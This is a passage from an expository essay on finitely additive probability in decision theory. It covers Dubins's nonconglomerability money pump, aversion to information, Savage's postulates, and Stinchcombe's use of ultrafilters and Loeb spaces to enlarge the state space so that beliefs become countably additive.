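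They also measured how large the failure can be. Any finitely additive probability P is a mixture of a countably additive probability, with weight 1 − β, and a purely finitely additive one (one with no countably additive part), with weight β. In Dubins's example, β is 1/4, the probability that the number comes from λ. For λ itself, β is 1.

No event's probability can exceed all its conditional probabilities by more than β. The proof is short:

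1. Suppose the conditional probability of E is below P(E) − b given every cell h₁, h₂, h₃, ….
2. Multiply each conditional probability by the probability of its cell and add the results. The events "E and h₁", "E and h₂" and so on then have a total probability of at most P(E) − b.
3. These events and the complement of E form a countable partition, whose probabilities add up to at most 1 − b.
4. The countably additive part of P ensures that the probabilities of any countable partition add up to at least 1 − β. Therefore b is at most β.

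The same bound applies when the conditional probabilities are all too high, because we can replace E with its complement. In Dubins's example the shift is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, which is less than 1/4. Schervish and colleagues proved that other events and partitions give shifts arbitrarily close to β.

An agent with beliefs λ can therefore go from thinking an event very unlikely to being certain of it, whichever answer it hears. It starts with probability 1/100 that the number is a multiple of 100. Suppose we sort the multiples of 100 into groups by how many times they can be halved before the result is odd, and add one of the remaining numbers to each group so that every number belongs to exactly one group. Each group then contains infinitely many multiples of 100, which together have positive probability, and one other number, which has probability zero. Whichever group the agent hears, it becomes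 certain that the number is a multiple of 100. Beforehand it would sell a ticket that pays $1 if the number is a multiple of 100 for 2 cents, and afterwards it would buy the ticket back for 98 cents, so it loses 96 cents in every state.

A question is safe if the probabilities of its answers add up to 1, because the shift cannot exceed the amount by which their sum falls short of 1. For example, an agent with beliefs λ can safely ask how many times the number can be halved. The answers 0, 1, 2 and so on have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. For any finite list of partitions, Schervish and colleagues describe merely finitely additive probabilities that are conglomerable in all of them. But those probabilities take only finitely many values, so they cannot be the beliefs of a Savage agent.

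Howson considers Dubins's result strongly paradoxical and argues that his rule about conjunctions of countably many certain events blocks it. The rule does block an extreme version of the example, in which heads always leads to λ. In that version, heads has probability 1/2 beforehand and 0 given any number, so heads is a union of countably many null events. But the rule does not block the version with 1/3, where every state has positive probability and only the impossible event is null, so it does not protect an agent from this kind of pump. The average of length and w also satisfies the rule, but half of that average is purely finitely additive, so some questions shift its probabilities by almost 1/2.

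An older example, which de Finetti credited to Paul Lévy, uses two numbers drawn independently from λ. Anyone who learns only the first number becomes certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many numbers are less than or equal to the first. Likewise, anyone who learns only the second becomes certain that the first is larger. Conglomerability must therefore fail for the partition by the first number, the partition by the second, or both. This is a weaker objection to Savage agents than Dubins's example, because drawing any particular number is a null event and Savage's postulates do not determine preferences given null events.

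### Agents that foresee the second trade

The agent in the pump is naive in that it treats each trade as if it were the last. An agent that expects the second offer can reason backwards. If it accepts the first trade, it will accept the second whatever the answer is, and end up with the gamble minus 4 utils. Before learning the number, it values that outcome at 26 utils and the gamble it already has at 30, so it refuses the first trade. It then has no reason to trade afterwards, and loses nothing.

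Foresight protects the agent only if it knows about the second offer in time. Foresight also makes the agent averse to information. Suppose the agent can choose between the prize and the gamble without any fee. If it chooses without knowing the number, it takes the prize, worth 35 utils. If it learns the number first, it will take the gamble, which is worth 30 utils to it before it learns the number. The agent would therefore give up as much as 5 utils to avoid learning the number before it chooses. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld discuss this consequence of finite additivity in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008).

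Someone who controls the announcement can exploit this aversion by charging the agent 4 utils for silence. The agent then has 31 utils in every state, although it could have had 35 by hearing the number and still choosing the prize. But unless it could bind itself, it would have chosen the gamble, which pays 0 or 60, so paying for silence does not leave it worse off in every state than it would otherwise have been. Paying is sensible for an agent that cannot control its later choices, but an agent with countably additive beliefs would never need to do so.

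In 1967 I. J. Good argued that expected-utility maximisers should always accept free, relevant information. In his proof, the value of deciding later is the average, over the possible answers, of the value of the best act given each answer. In Dubins's example that average is 40, since the gamble is worth 40 after every answer. But the agent values its plan to take the gamble after every answer at 30, so the proof fails for merely finitely additive beliefs.

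Refusing free information is not always irrational. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good assumes an agent is certain it will update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. An agent that doubts this may have good reason to avoid information it could misuse. This reason doesn't apply to the agent in Dubins's example, which is certain that it will update correctly and wants to avoid doing so.

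### Deriving belief from preference

Savage derived beliefs from preferences and de Finetti from betting prices, and both regarded their conditions as weak ones that exclude only self-defeating preferences. Seidenfeld and Schervish conclude that one cannot hold all three of the following claims:

- Coherent belief reduces to rational preference, so that Dutch book arguments of a general kind determine which beliefs are coherent.
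- Merely finitely additive beliefs are coherent.
- An agent's preferences can be rational even if no prize has the same value to it whatever happens.

Savage's P7 shows most clearly why it matters that prizes have a fixed value. Under P7, if one act is no better than each consequence of a second act, then the first act is no better than the second. Suppose the states are the numbers in Dubins's example, and the consequence in each state is the gamble given that number. The sure prize is worse than each of these consequences, since 35 is less than 40. P7 would then imply that the prize is no better than the gamble, but the agent strictly prefers the prize. An agent with these beliefs can satisfy P7 only if the gamble given a number does not count as a consequence.

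Savage can insist on this because a consequence is supposed to settle everything the agent cares about, and the gamble leaves open whether the agent gets 0 or 60. But few actual prizes do. John's six-egg omelet may turn out well or badly for reasons the table leaves out. Savage acknowledged that a consequence in a simplified description of a decision is an act in a fuller one. If P7 applies to such prizes as well, it excludes the merely finitely additive beliefs that Savage meant to allow. If it applies only to prizes of fixed value, his theory requires that such prizes exist, which is a stronger assumption about an agent's desires than the avoidance of self-defeat.

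Someone who keeps finite additivity without making such an assumption has to give up the first claim. The standards for belief would then come at least partly from something other than preference, and an agent's beliefs could be reasonable even though they lead it to make the two trades.

### Partitions with uncountably many cells

Defenders of finite additivity reply that countably additive beliefs have the same defect. *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2016) extends the theorem of Schervish and colleagues to larger partitions. It shows that, under some structural assumptions and Dubins's theory of conditional probability, a countably additive probability fails conglomerability in some uncountable partition unless it is additive over uncountable unions. The spinner's probability is not additive in this way, so Seidenfeld and colleagues' recipe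 produces a sure loss from uncountably many conditional bets.

The coin and spinner from the discussion of Easwaran's Comparative Principle illustrate the problem. For each y, the outcomes "heads and y", "tails and y/2" and "tails and y/2 + 1/2" form a group. If an agent that is told which group contains the outcome considers the group's three members equally likely, its probability of heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3, whichever group it is. These probabilities are the same as in Dubins's example, so the agent loses 4 utils on the same two trades.

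If this reply succeeds, conglomerability gives no special support to countable additivity. Requiring conglomerability only for countable partitions would be arbitrary, and requiring it for all partitions would rule out the spinner. Pruss (2012) had once held a similar view. He saw intuitive reasons for finite additivity and for unrestricted additivity, but none for stopping at countable additivity. Since unrestricted additivity is untenable, he favored finite additivity. He changed his mind when he learned about failures of conglomerability.

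In Dubins's example, every answer has positive probability, so the conditional probability of 1/3 is a ratio of probabilities that the agent already has. In the coin and spinner case, however, every group has probability zero, and neither the agent's beliefs about events nor Savage's postulates require it to consider the three members equally likely. It can instead calculate the conditional probability from small intervals. The probability of getting heads and a number between 0.40 and 0.41 is 0.005. The corresponding outcomes with tails lie in two intervals, each half as wide, and their total probability is also 0.005. The probability of heads therefore remains 1/2, and the pump fails.

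Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability generalises this method, but Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in a talk on unbounded variables that it can make the probability of one event given another depend on the question the agent asked. Suppose the spinner stops exactly at 1. If the agent asked for the number, the probability of heads is 1/2. If it asked for the number in the case of heads and the square root of the number in the case of tails, the answer 1 still means that the spinner stopped at 1. But square roots of random numbers between 0 and 1 are twice as dense near 1 as the numbers themselves, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

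Seidenfeld and colleagues add that appealing to Kolmogorov's theory begs the question, because the theory presupposes countable additivity. Some countably additive probabilities also lack conditional probabilities of the kind the theory requires. These are good objections to using the theory as a neutral account of conditional belief, but they do less to show that a countably additive agent is as exploitable as a merely finitely additive one. For ordinary questions about a coin and a spinner, the countably additive agent can respond to the answers in a way that avoids the loss, while the merely finitely additive agent must either accept the loss or depart from its own conditional preferences.

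Another reason to treat countable partitions differently does not depend on any theory of conditional probability. Someone has to tell the agent the answer, and there are only countably many finite strings of words and digits, so a question whose answers can all be written down has at most countably many answers. A question about a whole number meets this condition, but one about the spinner's exact position does not. An agent with countably additive beliefs is therefore safe from the pump for every question that anyone could answer in writing. A defender of finite additivity can reply that actual answers have a maximum length, which leaves only finitely many answers and makes merely finitely additive beliefs safe as well.

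## How a larger state space makes the beliefs countably additive

Under λ, the number is higher than any given integer with probability 1, although no integer is higher than all the others. If λ were countably additive, the intersection of these events would also have probability 1, but it is empty. Stinchcombe leaves the agent's probabilities as they are and adds states that belong to every event in such a sequence. Each integer has probability 0, and the added states together have probability 1.

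### Shrinking events and missing states

Every failure of countable additivity involves a sequence of this kind. Suppose the probability of the union of disjoint events E₁, E₂, E₃, … exceeds the sum of their probabilities by δ. Removing the first n events from the union leaves an event with probability at least δ, for any n, but removing all of them leaves the empty set. In Dubins's example, δ is the quarter of the probability that is not assigned to any particular number.

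John Kingman studied what such probabilities would mean for random processes in *Additive set functions and the theory of probability* (1967). He argued that when shrinking events keep a positive probability, the state space is "defective" and should be treated as part of a larger one.

For example, suppose a quantity is certain to jump from 0 to 1 at noon, but the only states are polynomial paths. For any finite set of times other than noon, some polynomial equals 0 at the times before noon and 1 at the times after. A finitely additive probability on the polynomials can therefore give probability 1 to the event that the path is at 0 one minute before noon and at 1 one minute after, and also to the corresponding events for half a minute, a third of a minute and so on. No polynomial belongs to all these events, because a polynomial cannot jump. The path that jumps at noon does belong to all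 of them, but it is missing from the state space. Stinchcombe reports that Kingman proved that every random process, however irregular, can be represented as a finitely additive probability on polynomial paths.

### Why one added state is too few

The missing states for λ are harder to picture. The simplest proposal adds a single state, ∞, above all the integers. As n grows, the uniform distribution on the integers from 1 to n shifts toward ∞, and in the limit all the probability is at ∞. This limit is countably additive, but it is no longer a lottery. The even numbers have probability 1/2 under λ, but in the limit their probability is 1 if ∞ counts as even and 0 if it counts as odd. Stinchcombe rejects the proposal because it destroys the fine divisibility that Savage's theory needs.

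The new space needs uncountably many added states. For any k, the integers divide into k sets of probability 1/k according to their remainder on division by k. Each added state can belong to the counterpart of only one of these sets, so its probability is at most 1/k. Because this holds for every k, each added state has probability zero, and by countable additivity so does any countable collection of them.

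### Conditions on the larger space

Stinchcombe sets out what a larger state space has to do before he constructs one. He calls the link between the old events and the new space adequate if it meets three conditions:

- **Events.** Each old event E has a copy E⁺ in the new space. Different events have different copies, and the copying preserves complements and finite unions and intersections. The copy of "even and higher than ten", for instance, is the overlap of the copies of "even" and "higher than ten".
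- **States.** Each old state s has a counterpart in the new space, which belongs to E⁺ whenever s belongs to E. E⁺ usually contains added states as well.
- **Probabilities.** The copy of an event inherits its probability, so P⁺(E⁺) = P(E). For every finitely additive P, exactly one countably additive probability on the events of the new space has these values.

The copying cannot preserve all infinite intersections. No integer is higher than every n, so the intersection of all the events "higher than n" is empty, and so is its copy. But the copies of these events each have probability 1 under λ⁺. Since λ⁺ is countably additive, the intersection of the copies also has probability 1, and it consists entirely of added states.

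For the same reason, the copy of the event "some integer comes up" is the whole new space, which is larger than the union of the copies of "1 comes up", "2 comes up" and so on. That union contains only the old integers.

Stinchcombe also describes the added states in terms of propositions, where an event is the set of states in which some proposition is true. Some infinite conjunctions of propositions are false in every old state, even though any finite part of them is true in some old state. The added states make such conjunctions true.

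### Ultrafilters as states

A state is supposed to settle every relevant question. Once we know that the number is 7, we know that it is odd, prime and less than ten. The number 7 therefore determines a complete list of the events that occur. Any such list has these properties:

1. For every event, the list contains either that event or its complement, but not both.
2. If two events are on the list, so is their intersection.
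3. If an event is on the list, so is every event that includes it.
4. The empty event is not on the list.

A list of events with these properties is called an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter is principal if it consists of all the events that contain a particular integer. The others are called free, and these are the added states. A free ultrafilter amounts to a consistent set of answers to every question about the number, but no integer fits all of them. The table compares two integers with one possible free ultrafilter.

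| Event | 7 | 12 | An added state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | no | yes | yes |
| Multiple of 3 | no | yes | no |
| Power of 2 | no | no | no |
| Higher than ten | no | yes | yes |
| Higher than a million | no | no | yes |
| Higher than n, for every other n | not for all | not for all | yes |

We can build a free ultrafilter from a list of all the events "higher than n". Any finite number of these events have infinitely many integers in common. Given any other event, such as "even", we can add it or, failing that, its complement to the list without losing this property. If neither could be added, the events in some finite selection from the list would have only finitely many even numbers in common, and those in another would have only finitely many odd numbers in common. All the events in the two selections would then have only finitely many integers in common, which contradicts the property.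 The axiom of choice lets us continue until the list contains every event or its complement.

Nobody can write out a free ultrafilter in full. Sleziak and Ziman (2013), in *Range of density measures*, point to a model of set theory without the axiom of choice in which no finitely additive probability on all sets of integers gives every integer probability zero. That model has no free ultrafilters either, because a free ultrafilter would define such a probability by giving 1 to the sets it contains and 0 to the rest.

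The set of all ultrafilters is called the Stone space of the integers, after the mathematician Marshall Stone. It contains one principal ultrafilter for each integer and, according to *Hyperintegers and Nonstandard Techniques in Combinatorics of Numbers* (2012), 2^(2^ℵ₀) free ones, which is more than there are real numbers. The copy E⁺ of an event E is the set of ultrafilters that have E on their list. Copying preserves complements by property 1 and intersections by properties 2 and 3. The counterpart of an integer is its principal ultrafilter.

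### Why the new probability is countably additive

The copies inherit finite additivity from P. To show that they also satisfy countable additivity, suppose that the copies of E₁, E₂, E₃, … together cover the copy of some event E. Then finitely many of the original events already cover E:

1. If they did not, then for every n some integer would belong to E but to none of the first n events.
2. Let Rₙ be the set of all such integers. The sets R₁, R₂, R₃, … shrink but are never empty, so any finite number of them have a member in common.
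3. We can therefore put all of them on one list and extend it to an ultrafilter, by the same method as before.
4. This ultrafilter belongs to E⁺ but to none of the copies of E₁, E₂, E₃, …, which contradicts the assumption that these copies cover E⁺.

Mathematicians call this property compactness. It implies that the union of the copies of infinitely many disjoint, non-empty events is never itself the copy of an event. Any finitely additive probability on the copies is therefore countably additive. *Density measures on a certain flow* (2016) gives this argument in one sentence.

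By Carathéodory's extension theorem, a probability that is countably additive on a collection of sets closed under complements and finite unions has exactly one countably additive extension to the σ-algebra that the collection generates. To find the probability of a set in this σ-algebra, one covers it with countably many sets from the collection and adds up their probabilities. The set's probability is the infimum of these totals over all such covers.

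Under λ⁺, each old integer has probability zero, because it is the only state in the copy of an event of probability zero. There are countably many old integers, so by countable additivity the set of all of them also has probability zero, as *On Borel structures in the Banach space C(βω)* (2013) also notes. All the probability therefore belongs to the added states. For example, the copy of the even numbers still has probability 1/2, but all of it comes from added states. Each added state also has probability zero on its own, because for every k it belongs to the copy of a remainder class modulo k, and that copy has probability 1/k.

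If an agent is certain that the number comes from the coin lottery, the old integers keep probability 1 and the added states have probability 0, so the enlargement makes no difference. Adams's agent has beliefs that are an even mixture of the two lotteries, so the old integers together have probability 1/2, and so do the added states together.

The construction works for any set of states, but if there are uncountably many, the old states may not form an event in the new space, so we cannot say how much of the probability they keep. Some single states also lack a probability. Cardona, Mejía and Uribe-Zapata (2025), in *Finitely additive measures on Boolean algebras*, consider an agent that is certain of every event in one free ultrafilter. Covers by copies do not determine the probability of that ultrafilter as a single state, because every cover of it has a total probability of at least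 1, and so does every cover of all the other states.

One can extend the probability further, to all Borel sets of the Stone space. The agent in this example then assigns probability 1 to its ultrafilter. *Density measures on a certain flow* describes this extension as unique. Cardona and colleagues claim uniqueness only among regular extensions, for which every event can be approximated from outside by open sets and from inside by compact sets. This difference does not affect Stinchcombe's results, because the smaller collection of events is enough to evaluate the agent's acts.

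### What an act yields at an added state

An act on the integers specifies a consequence for each integer but none for the added states. Suppose an act f pays between 0 and 1 dollar, and let u be a free ultrafilter. Exactly one of the events "f pays less than 50 cents" and "f pays at least 50 cents" is on u's list. If it is the first, exactly one of "f pays less than 25 cents" and "f pays at least 25 but less than 50 cents" is on the list. Repeatedly halving the range narrows it to a single amount, called the limit of f along u, and the extended act f⁺ pays this amount at u. The same procedure gives f's original payment at each integer.

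If f pays 1/n dollars at the number n, then f⁺ pays nothing at any added state, because every free ultrafilter contains "n is greater than N" for every N, which keeps the payoff below 1/N dollars for every N. If f(n) is instead the fractional part of n√2, then f⁺ takes every value from 0 to 1 across the added states.

The extended act f⁺ has the same expected value as the original act f. If we round f to finitely many values, the rounded act takes each value on an event whose copy has the same probability, so its expected value is the same in both spaces. With finer rounding, the rounded act gets as close as we like to f in the original space and to f⁺ in the larger one, so f and f⁺ have the same expected value. Cardona and colleagues prove the equality for every bounded function that has an integral under the original probability, even when not every set of states is an event.

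One can also construct λ by taking limits along an ultrafilter. The share of the first n numbers that begin with the digit 1 has no ordinary limit as n grows, but it has a limit along any free ultrafilter. *On additive property of finitely additive measures* (2019) defines the probability of each set as the limit of its share along a free ultrafilter, so a single ultrafilter determines the probability of every set.

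### Stinchcombe's theorem and its conditions

Extending an act by limits requires a notion of closeness between consequences, so Stinchcombe assumes that the consequences form a complete separable metric space. This means that any two consequences have a distance between them, every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space, and some countable set of consequences has members arbitrarily close to every consequence. Amounts of money form such a space.

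He also assumes that every act is nearly compactly supported. For money, this means that for any ε > 0, some bounded range contains the act's payment with probability greater than 1 − ε. Every act meets this condition if beliefs are countably additive. Under λ, an act that pays n dollars at the number n fails it, because it pays more than any given sum with probability 1. Its limit at an added state would have to be an infinite amount of money, which is not among the consequences.

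Under these two assumptions, Stinchcombe proves that there is an adequate larger space on which each act a has an extension a⁺ such that

∫ v(a⁺) dP⁺ = ∫ v(a) dP

for every bounded, continuous function v of the consequences. If the agent's utility is continuous, we can let v be the utility function. Every act then keeps its expected utility, so the agent ranks the extended acts exactly as it ranked the originals. If the consequences form a compact space, such as the amounts from 0 to 100 dollars, the same space and the same extended acts work whatever the agent believes.

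Simple acts need none of these assumptions. An act that yields x₁ on E₁, x₂ on E₂ and so on up to xₙ on Eₙ extends to one that yields the same consequences on the copies of those events. Each consequence keeps its exact probability, and the formula holds for every function v, continuous or not.

For other acts, the exact distribution of consequences can change. The act that pays 1/n dollars pays a positive amount with probability 1 under λ, while its extension pays nothing with probability 1 under λ⁺. The two acts have the same expected utility if the utility function is continuous, but their expected utilities can differ if it has a jump. Suppose that receiving nothing has utility 0 and receiving x dollars has utility (1 + x)/2 for every positive x up to 1, as Savage's postulates permit. The original act then has expected utility 1/2 and its extension has expected utility 0, so the agent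 strictly prefers the original act to receiving nothing but is indifferent between the extension and receiving nothing.

Savage assumed nothing about which consequences are close to each other. Stinchcombe proposes enlarging the set of consequences too, so that every bounded utility function on the old consequences has a continuous extension to the new ones. In the example, this would add a consequence that is better than receiving nothing but worse than any positive sum of money, and a limit for the act that pays n dollars. He says that his results still hold if the definitions are suitably changed, but he leaves out the details on his editor's advice. The published theorem therefore covers only part of Savage's theory, including the most familiar case, in which consequences are sums of money within fixed limits and utility is continuous.

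The theorem also applies to some agents that do not maximise expected utility. It applies if the agent's preferences depend only on how likely each consequence is, and the agent is indifferent between acts whenever every bounded, continuous function of the consequences has the same expected value under both. Stinchcombe mentions rank-dependent utility, in which the weight of a consequence depends on both its probability and its rank among the possible consequences.

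New states make new acts possible. Stinchcombe proves that if P is convex-ranged, every new act has the same distribution of consequences as the extension of some old act, so the new acts do not expand the agent's choices beyond those in the original problem.

### Loeb's construction

Stinchcombe's own proof uses a different space, based on work that Peter Loeb published in 1975. It relies on nonstandard analysis, which extends ordinary number systems with infinite and infinitely small numbers. For λ, a simple version goes like this:

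1. Extend the integers to the hyperintegers. Some of these are infinite, meaning larger than every ordinary integer, but the usual rules of arithmetic still apply to them. Each set E of integers has an extension \*E. The extension of the even numbers, for example, includes the infinite hyperintegers that are divisible by 2.
2. Choose an infinite hyperinteger H and imagine a fair lottery with tickets numbered from 1 to H. Each ticket has probability 1/H, which is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number.
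3. Let the probability of \*E be the number of its tickets divided by H. For the even numbers this is 1/2 if H is even and 1/2 − 1/(2H) if H is odd.
4. Round every probability to the nearest ordinary real number. The even numbers now have probability 1/2, the multiples of 7 have probability 1/7, and the first million numbers have probability 0, because a million divided by H is infinitely small.
5. Extend the rounded probabilities to a σ-algebra by Carathéodory's theorem. The theorem applies because, in a rich enough system of hyperintegers, a shrinking sequence of non-empty sets always has a common member, provided the sets are "internal", meaning that the ordinary rules of arithmetic and counting apply to them.

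Each ordinary integer has probability zero, so together they again have probability zero. Loeb's space makes the uniform lottery easier to picture than the Stone space does, because it represents the lottery as a fair one with a definite, though infinite, number of tickets. For an agent with other beliefs, Stinchcombe extends P itself to the internal sets and then rounds the resulting probabilities.

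A hyperinteger also determines an ultrafilter on the old events, because for each event E it either belongs to \*E or does not. Many hyperintegers determine the same ultrafilter, and merging those that do turns Loeb's space into the Stone space.

### Minimal enlargements

Loeb's space contains more states than the problem requires, because two different hyperintegers can belong to exactly the same events from the original problem. Stinchcombe worries that too many states might allow beliefs unlike any that the agent could have had before. Suppose the original problem has two states, rain and dry weather, so each act has at most two possible consequences. Someone could replace these states with the numbers from 0 to 1, letting the lower half stand for rain and the upper half for dry weather. An agent with a uniform distribution over the interval could then face gambles with infinitely many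 possible consequences.

To exclude such cases, Stinchcombe calls an enlargement minimal if every countably additive probability on it comes from some finitely additive probability on the old events. By a theorem of Kingman's, a minimal enlargement has the same structure of events as the Stone space. He proves that a minimal enlargement exists under the assumptions of his main theorem. If the consequences form a compact space and every measurable function is an act, a single minimal enlargement works for all beliefs.

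Taken literally, his requirement that probabilities extend uniquely already makes an enlargement minimal. Any countably additive probability on the new space assigns values to the copies of the old events, and these values define a finitely additive probability on the old events. Since that probability has only one extension, its extension must be the probability we started with. The interval in the weather example fails the requirement, because a 30% chance of rain does not determine how the 30% is spread over the lower half.

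Loeb's space also fails this condition if every internal set counts as an event, because the probabilities of the old events do not determine how to divide probability among hyperintegers that belong to the copies of exactly the same old events. Loeb's theorem gives a unique extension only once every internal set has a probability. This is a flaw in the definition more than in the theorem. If only the sets generated by the copies count as events, the extension is unique and the extended acts are still measurable.

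The Stone space is minimal, but it lacks most of the convenient features of the integers or the interval from 0 to 1, and nobody can completely describe any of its added states. Stinchcombe replies that a theory of choice should not depend on special features of the state space. Anyone who finds the Stone space too strange can instead use Loeb's space, whose states obey the same elementary rules as the original ones.

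Mathematicians had known for decades that they could use Stone's work to replace finitely additive probabilities with countably additive ones. Bingham (2010), in *Finite additivity versus countable additivity*, quotes a reviewer, Uhl, who described a finitely additive measure as a countably additive one that had been "cheated on its domain". The idea had also appeared in the theory of subjective probability before Stinchcombe. Villegas (1964), in *On Qualitative Probability σ-Algebras*, studied rankings of events by how likely they are judged to be. He proved that any such ranking with the properties Savage used to derive numerical probabilities extends to one that satisfies a continuity axiom, which guarantees countable additivity. He concluded that there is "no loss in generality" in considering only rankings that satisfy the axiom.

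Stinchcombe uses the same space but disagrees with that conclusion. In the enlarged problem, the states are more complicated, the agent can no longer assign a probability to every set of them, and the dominance failures and money pumps of the original do not arise. He therefore regards the two as different decision problems, however closely they match.

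## Whether the larger state space answers the results

According to Stinchcombe, the arguments for the dominance failure and both money pumps leave out an event of positive probability. This event is empty in the original state space but contains added states in the larger one. Once we count those states, the agent's valuations agree with an ordinary countably additive calculation. Whether this excuses the agent depends on whether an added state could be the actual one.

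### Dominance on a null event

Wakker's two acts pay 1/n and 1/(n + 1) dollars at the number n, and both pay nothing at every added state. The first act is therefore better only at the ordinary integers. For an agent with beliefs λ, the ordinary integers together have probability 0, because the added states together have probability 1.

Stinchcombe calls this "dominance on a null set". Agents with countably additive beliefs ignore such advantages too. For example, someone betting on a spinner would pay nothing for an extra dollar that she receives only if the spinner stops exactly at the top.

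The explanation covers every case in which a Savage agent is indifferent between an act and one that dominates it. In each such case, the probability that the gain in utility exceeds 1/k must be zero for every positive integer k. The gain is bounded, so we can extend it to the added states by taking limits. The extended gain is then positive on a countable union of null events, which is itself null on the larger space.

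The original acts don't specify what they yield at the added states, but the theorist is not free to decide this. If the theorist were free, Wakker's first act could be made to pay a cent more than the second at every added state, and the agent ought then to prefer it. But the extended acts must keep their expected utility both overall and given each original event, and only one assignment of utilities does this, apart from changes on a null event. The agent's own preferences therefore determine what its acts are worth at the added states, so those values cannot give it an independent reason to be indifferent.

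### States where the agent loses no bet

Adams's agent receives 50 cents for accepting all the bets and pays 90 cents when one of the numbers 1, 2, 3, … comes up. At an added state none of them comes up, so the agent keeps the 50 cents.

| True state | Probability | Received | Paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary integer | 1/2 | 50 cents | 90 cents | −40 cents |
| An added state | 1/2 | 50 cents | 0 | +50 cents |

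The expected gain from all the bets is 5 cents, which is also the limit of the expected gains from the first N bets. The sudden drop to −40 cents disappears. The same is true for the Savage agent with beliefs λ, whose bets each concern a group of even numbers and one odd number. The added states where the number is odd have probability 1/2, and the agent loses no bet at any of them.

The agent still refuses a contract to lose 40 cents whatever happens. That contract is a constant act, so its extension also loses 40 cents at the added states, where the extended bets together gain 50 cents. The contract and the full set of bets were therefore the same act on the original states but are different acts on the larger space, and the agent can consistently accept every bet and refuse the contract. But the contract and the bets have different results only if no ordinary integer comes up, so a trader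 who is sure that one will come up sees no difference between them.

### The answer missing from the question

In Dubins's example, the quarter of the probability that belongs to no particular number falls on an event that consists entirely of added states. Given this event, heads is certain, because λ is used only after heads. The overall probability of heads is therefore

3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2,

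as it should be. The gamble is worth 40 utils given any number and nothing given the omitted event, for an average of 30. The agent is right to prefer the prize of 35 utils before it hears the answer and also right to prefer the gamble once it hears a number.

The first trade is then a good one even for an agent that foresees the second offer. If the agent learns that the true state is an added one, it knows that the coin landed heads and refuses to give up the prize, so it keeps 33 utils. Otherwise it makes the second trade, which leaves it with an expected 36 utils. The average is 35.25 utils, compared with 30 for refusing to trade at all. Stinchcombe concludes that the original account of the pump only partly describes the agent's final position, because it leaves out what happens on the omitted event.

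The omitted event also explains why conditional probabilities can shift by at most 1 minus the total probability of the answers. In the earlier example, an agent with beliefs λ went from probability 1/100 to certainty that a number was a multiple of 100, whichever group the announcer named. Those groups have a total probability of 1/100. The omitted event has the other 99/100, and at almost all of its states the number is not a multiple of 100.

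### Unobserved states

The case for adding states is strongest when the original list was plainly incomplete. Suppose a machine tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the agent thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to have tails on both sides. Someone lists the possible results as 1 toss, 2 tosses, 3 tosses and so on, but forgets that the machine may never stop. Adding the state "never" corrects this mistake. Without that state, the agent's beliefs look exactly like those of Adams's agent, because its probability that the machine needs more than n tosses stays above 1/2 for every n. It would accept his bets, and it would be right to, because it keeps 50 cents if the machine runs forever.

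Stinchcombe thinks this is the right view of added states in general. He calls them "initially unobserved", a referee's phrase, but no less real than the others. His main reason is that the new decision problem closely matches the old one. Kingman's *Additive set functions and the theory of probability* supports the same view, since the path that jumps at noon is missing from the polynomial paths, yet anyone can describe it and many people would consider it possible.

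De Finetti disagreed. In the second volume of *Theory of Probability* (1975), he wrote that Kingman's approach assigns the missing probability to "new fictitious entities" so that everything adds up, and he complained that some people even consider them real. In Stinchcombe's reconstruction of his reasoning, nobody can observe a process at more than finitely many times, and finitely many observations are not enough to tell a jump from a steep continuous path. On this view the jump is fictitious, and the polynomial paths leave out nothing that anyone could observe.

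### Evidence for an added state

De Finetti's point applies more strongly to λ. Any finite number of original events that occur at an added state share at least one integer, by the definition of an ultrafilter. Suppose an investigator learns that the number is even, is not a multiple of 3 and exceeds a billion. Some added states and infinitely many integers fit these facts, and the same will be true after any finite number of further questions.

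Evidence can still make an added state more probable. If Adams's agent learns that the number is higher than ten, its probability for an added state rises from 50% to 99.9%. The rise is this large because the agent gave so little probability to large integers in the coin lottery. Someone who began with a countably additive distribution spread over much larger numbers could explain the same evidence without any added states.

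A single number, however, is enough to rule out every added state. Stinchcombe takes an example from David Heath and William Sudderth in which a statistician wants to identify an integer. She observes the integer just above or just below it, each with probability 1/2. Half of her prior belief is countably additive, gives every integer a positive probability and splits evenly between odd and even numbers. The other half is a uniform lottery over the even integers, positive and negative.

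The weight of the uniform lottery rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if she learns only that her observation is odd, but falls to 0 if she learns that it is a particular number, such as 7. Stinchcombe interprets the uniform half of the probability as lying at ideal points to the left and right of the integers. But no such point can lie next to an ordinary integer, so an instrument that displays ordinary integers could never show an observation from an ideal point.

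Watching the machine run for a year cannot prove that it will never stop, but examining the coin may show that both sides are tails. Comparable evidence for λ would have to concern a kind of process that nobody has described, one whose result is odd or even and leaves a definite remainder on division by every positive integer, yet is not an ordinary integer.

Liu proposes a different test, "conceptual realism", which requires that the theorist who uses an idealisation be able to conceive of it. Imagining a more powerful agent who could do so is not enough. Liu uses this test against sets without a length, but we can also apply it to the added states. A free ultrafilter on all sets of integers does badly, since nobody can work out its full list of events.

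Much of the difficulty comes from treating every set of integers as an event. If we keep only the finite sets, the sets of numbers with a given remainder, and their finite combinations, an added state needs to specify only a consistent remainder for each divisor. In one such state, the number is larger than every ordinary integer and leaves remainder 1 when divided by any ordinary integer greater than 1. A theorist can understand that description completely, and these events are enough for Wakker's acts and Adams's bets. Liu's standard therefore counts more against treating every set as an event than against adding states, though being able to conceive of a state is no evidence that it could be actual.

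Voting theory suggests a less literal way to understand the added states. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with finitely many voters, a rule that meets his conditions must make one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters, a rule can avoid this by using a free ultrafilter of groups and letting any group in it decide. Stinchcombe notes that Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann identified the corresponding added points as "invisible dictators". Such a point only summarises which groups of actual voters prevail, and an added state might likewise only summarise which events the agent considers certain. On this reading, an added state could not occur, so the agent can no longer defend Adams's bets by pointing to states where it wins 50 cents.

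Stinchcombe acknowledges that critics who call the added states fictions can say the same of the money pumps, which also depend on infinite constructions. De Finetti could consistently reject both the states and the pumps. This is a good answer to Adams's infinitely many simultaneous bets, but a weaker one to the two-trade pump. In every original state of that pump, the announcer names one whole number and the parties make two trades, and only in the added states would the announcer have to give an answer that nobody could write down.

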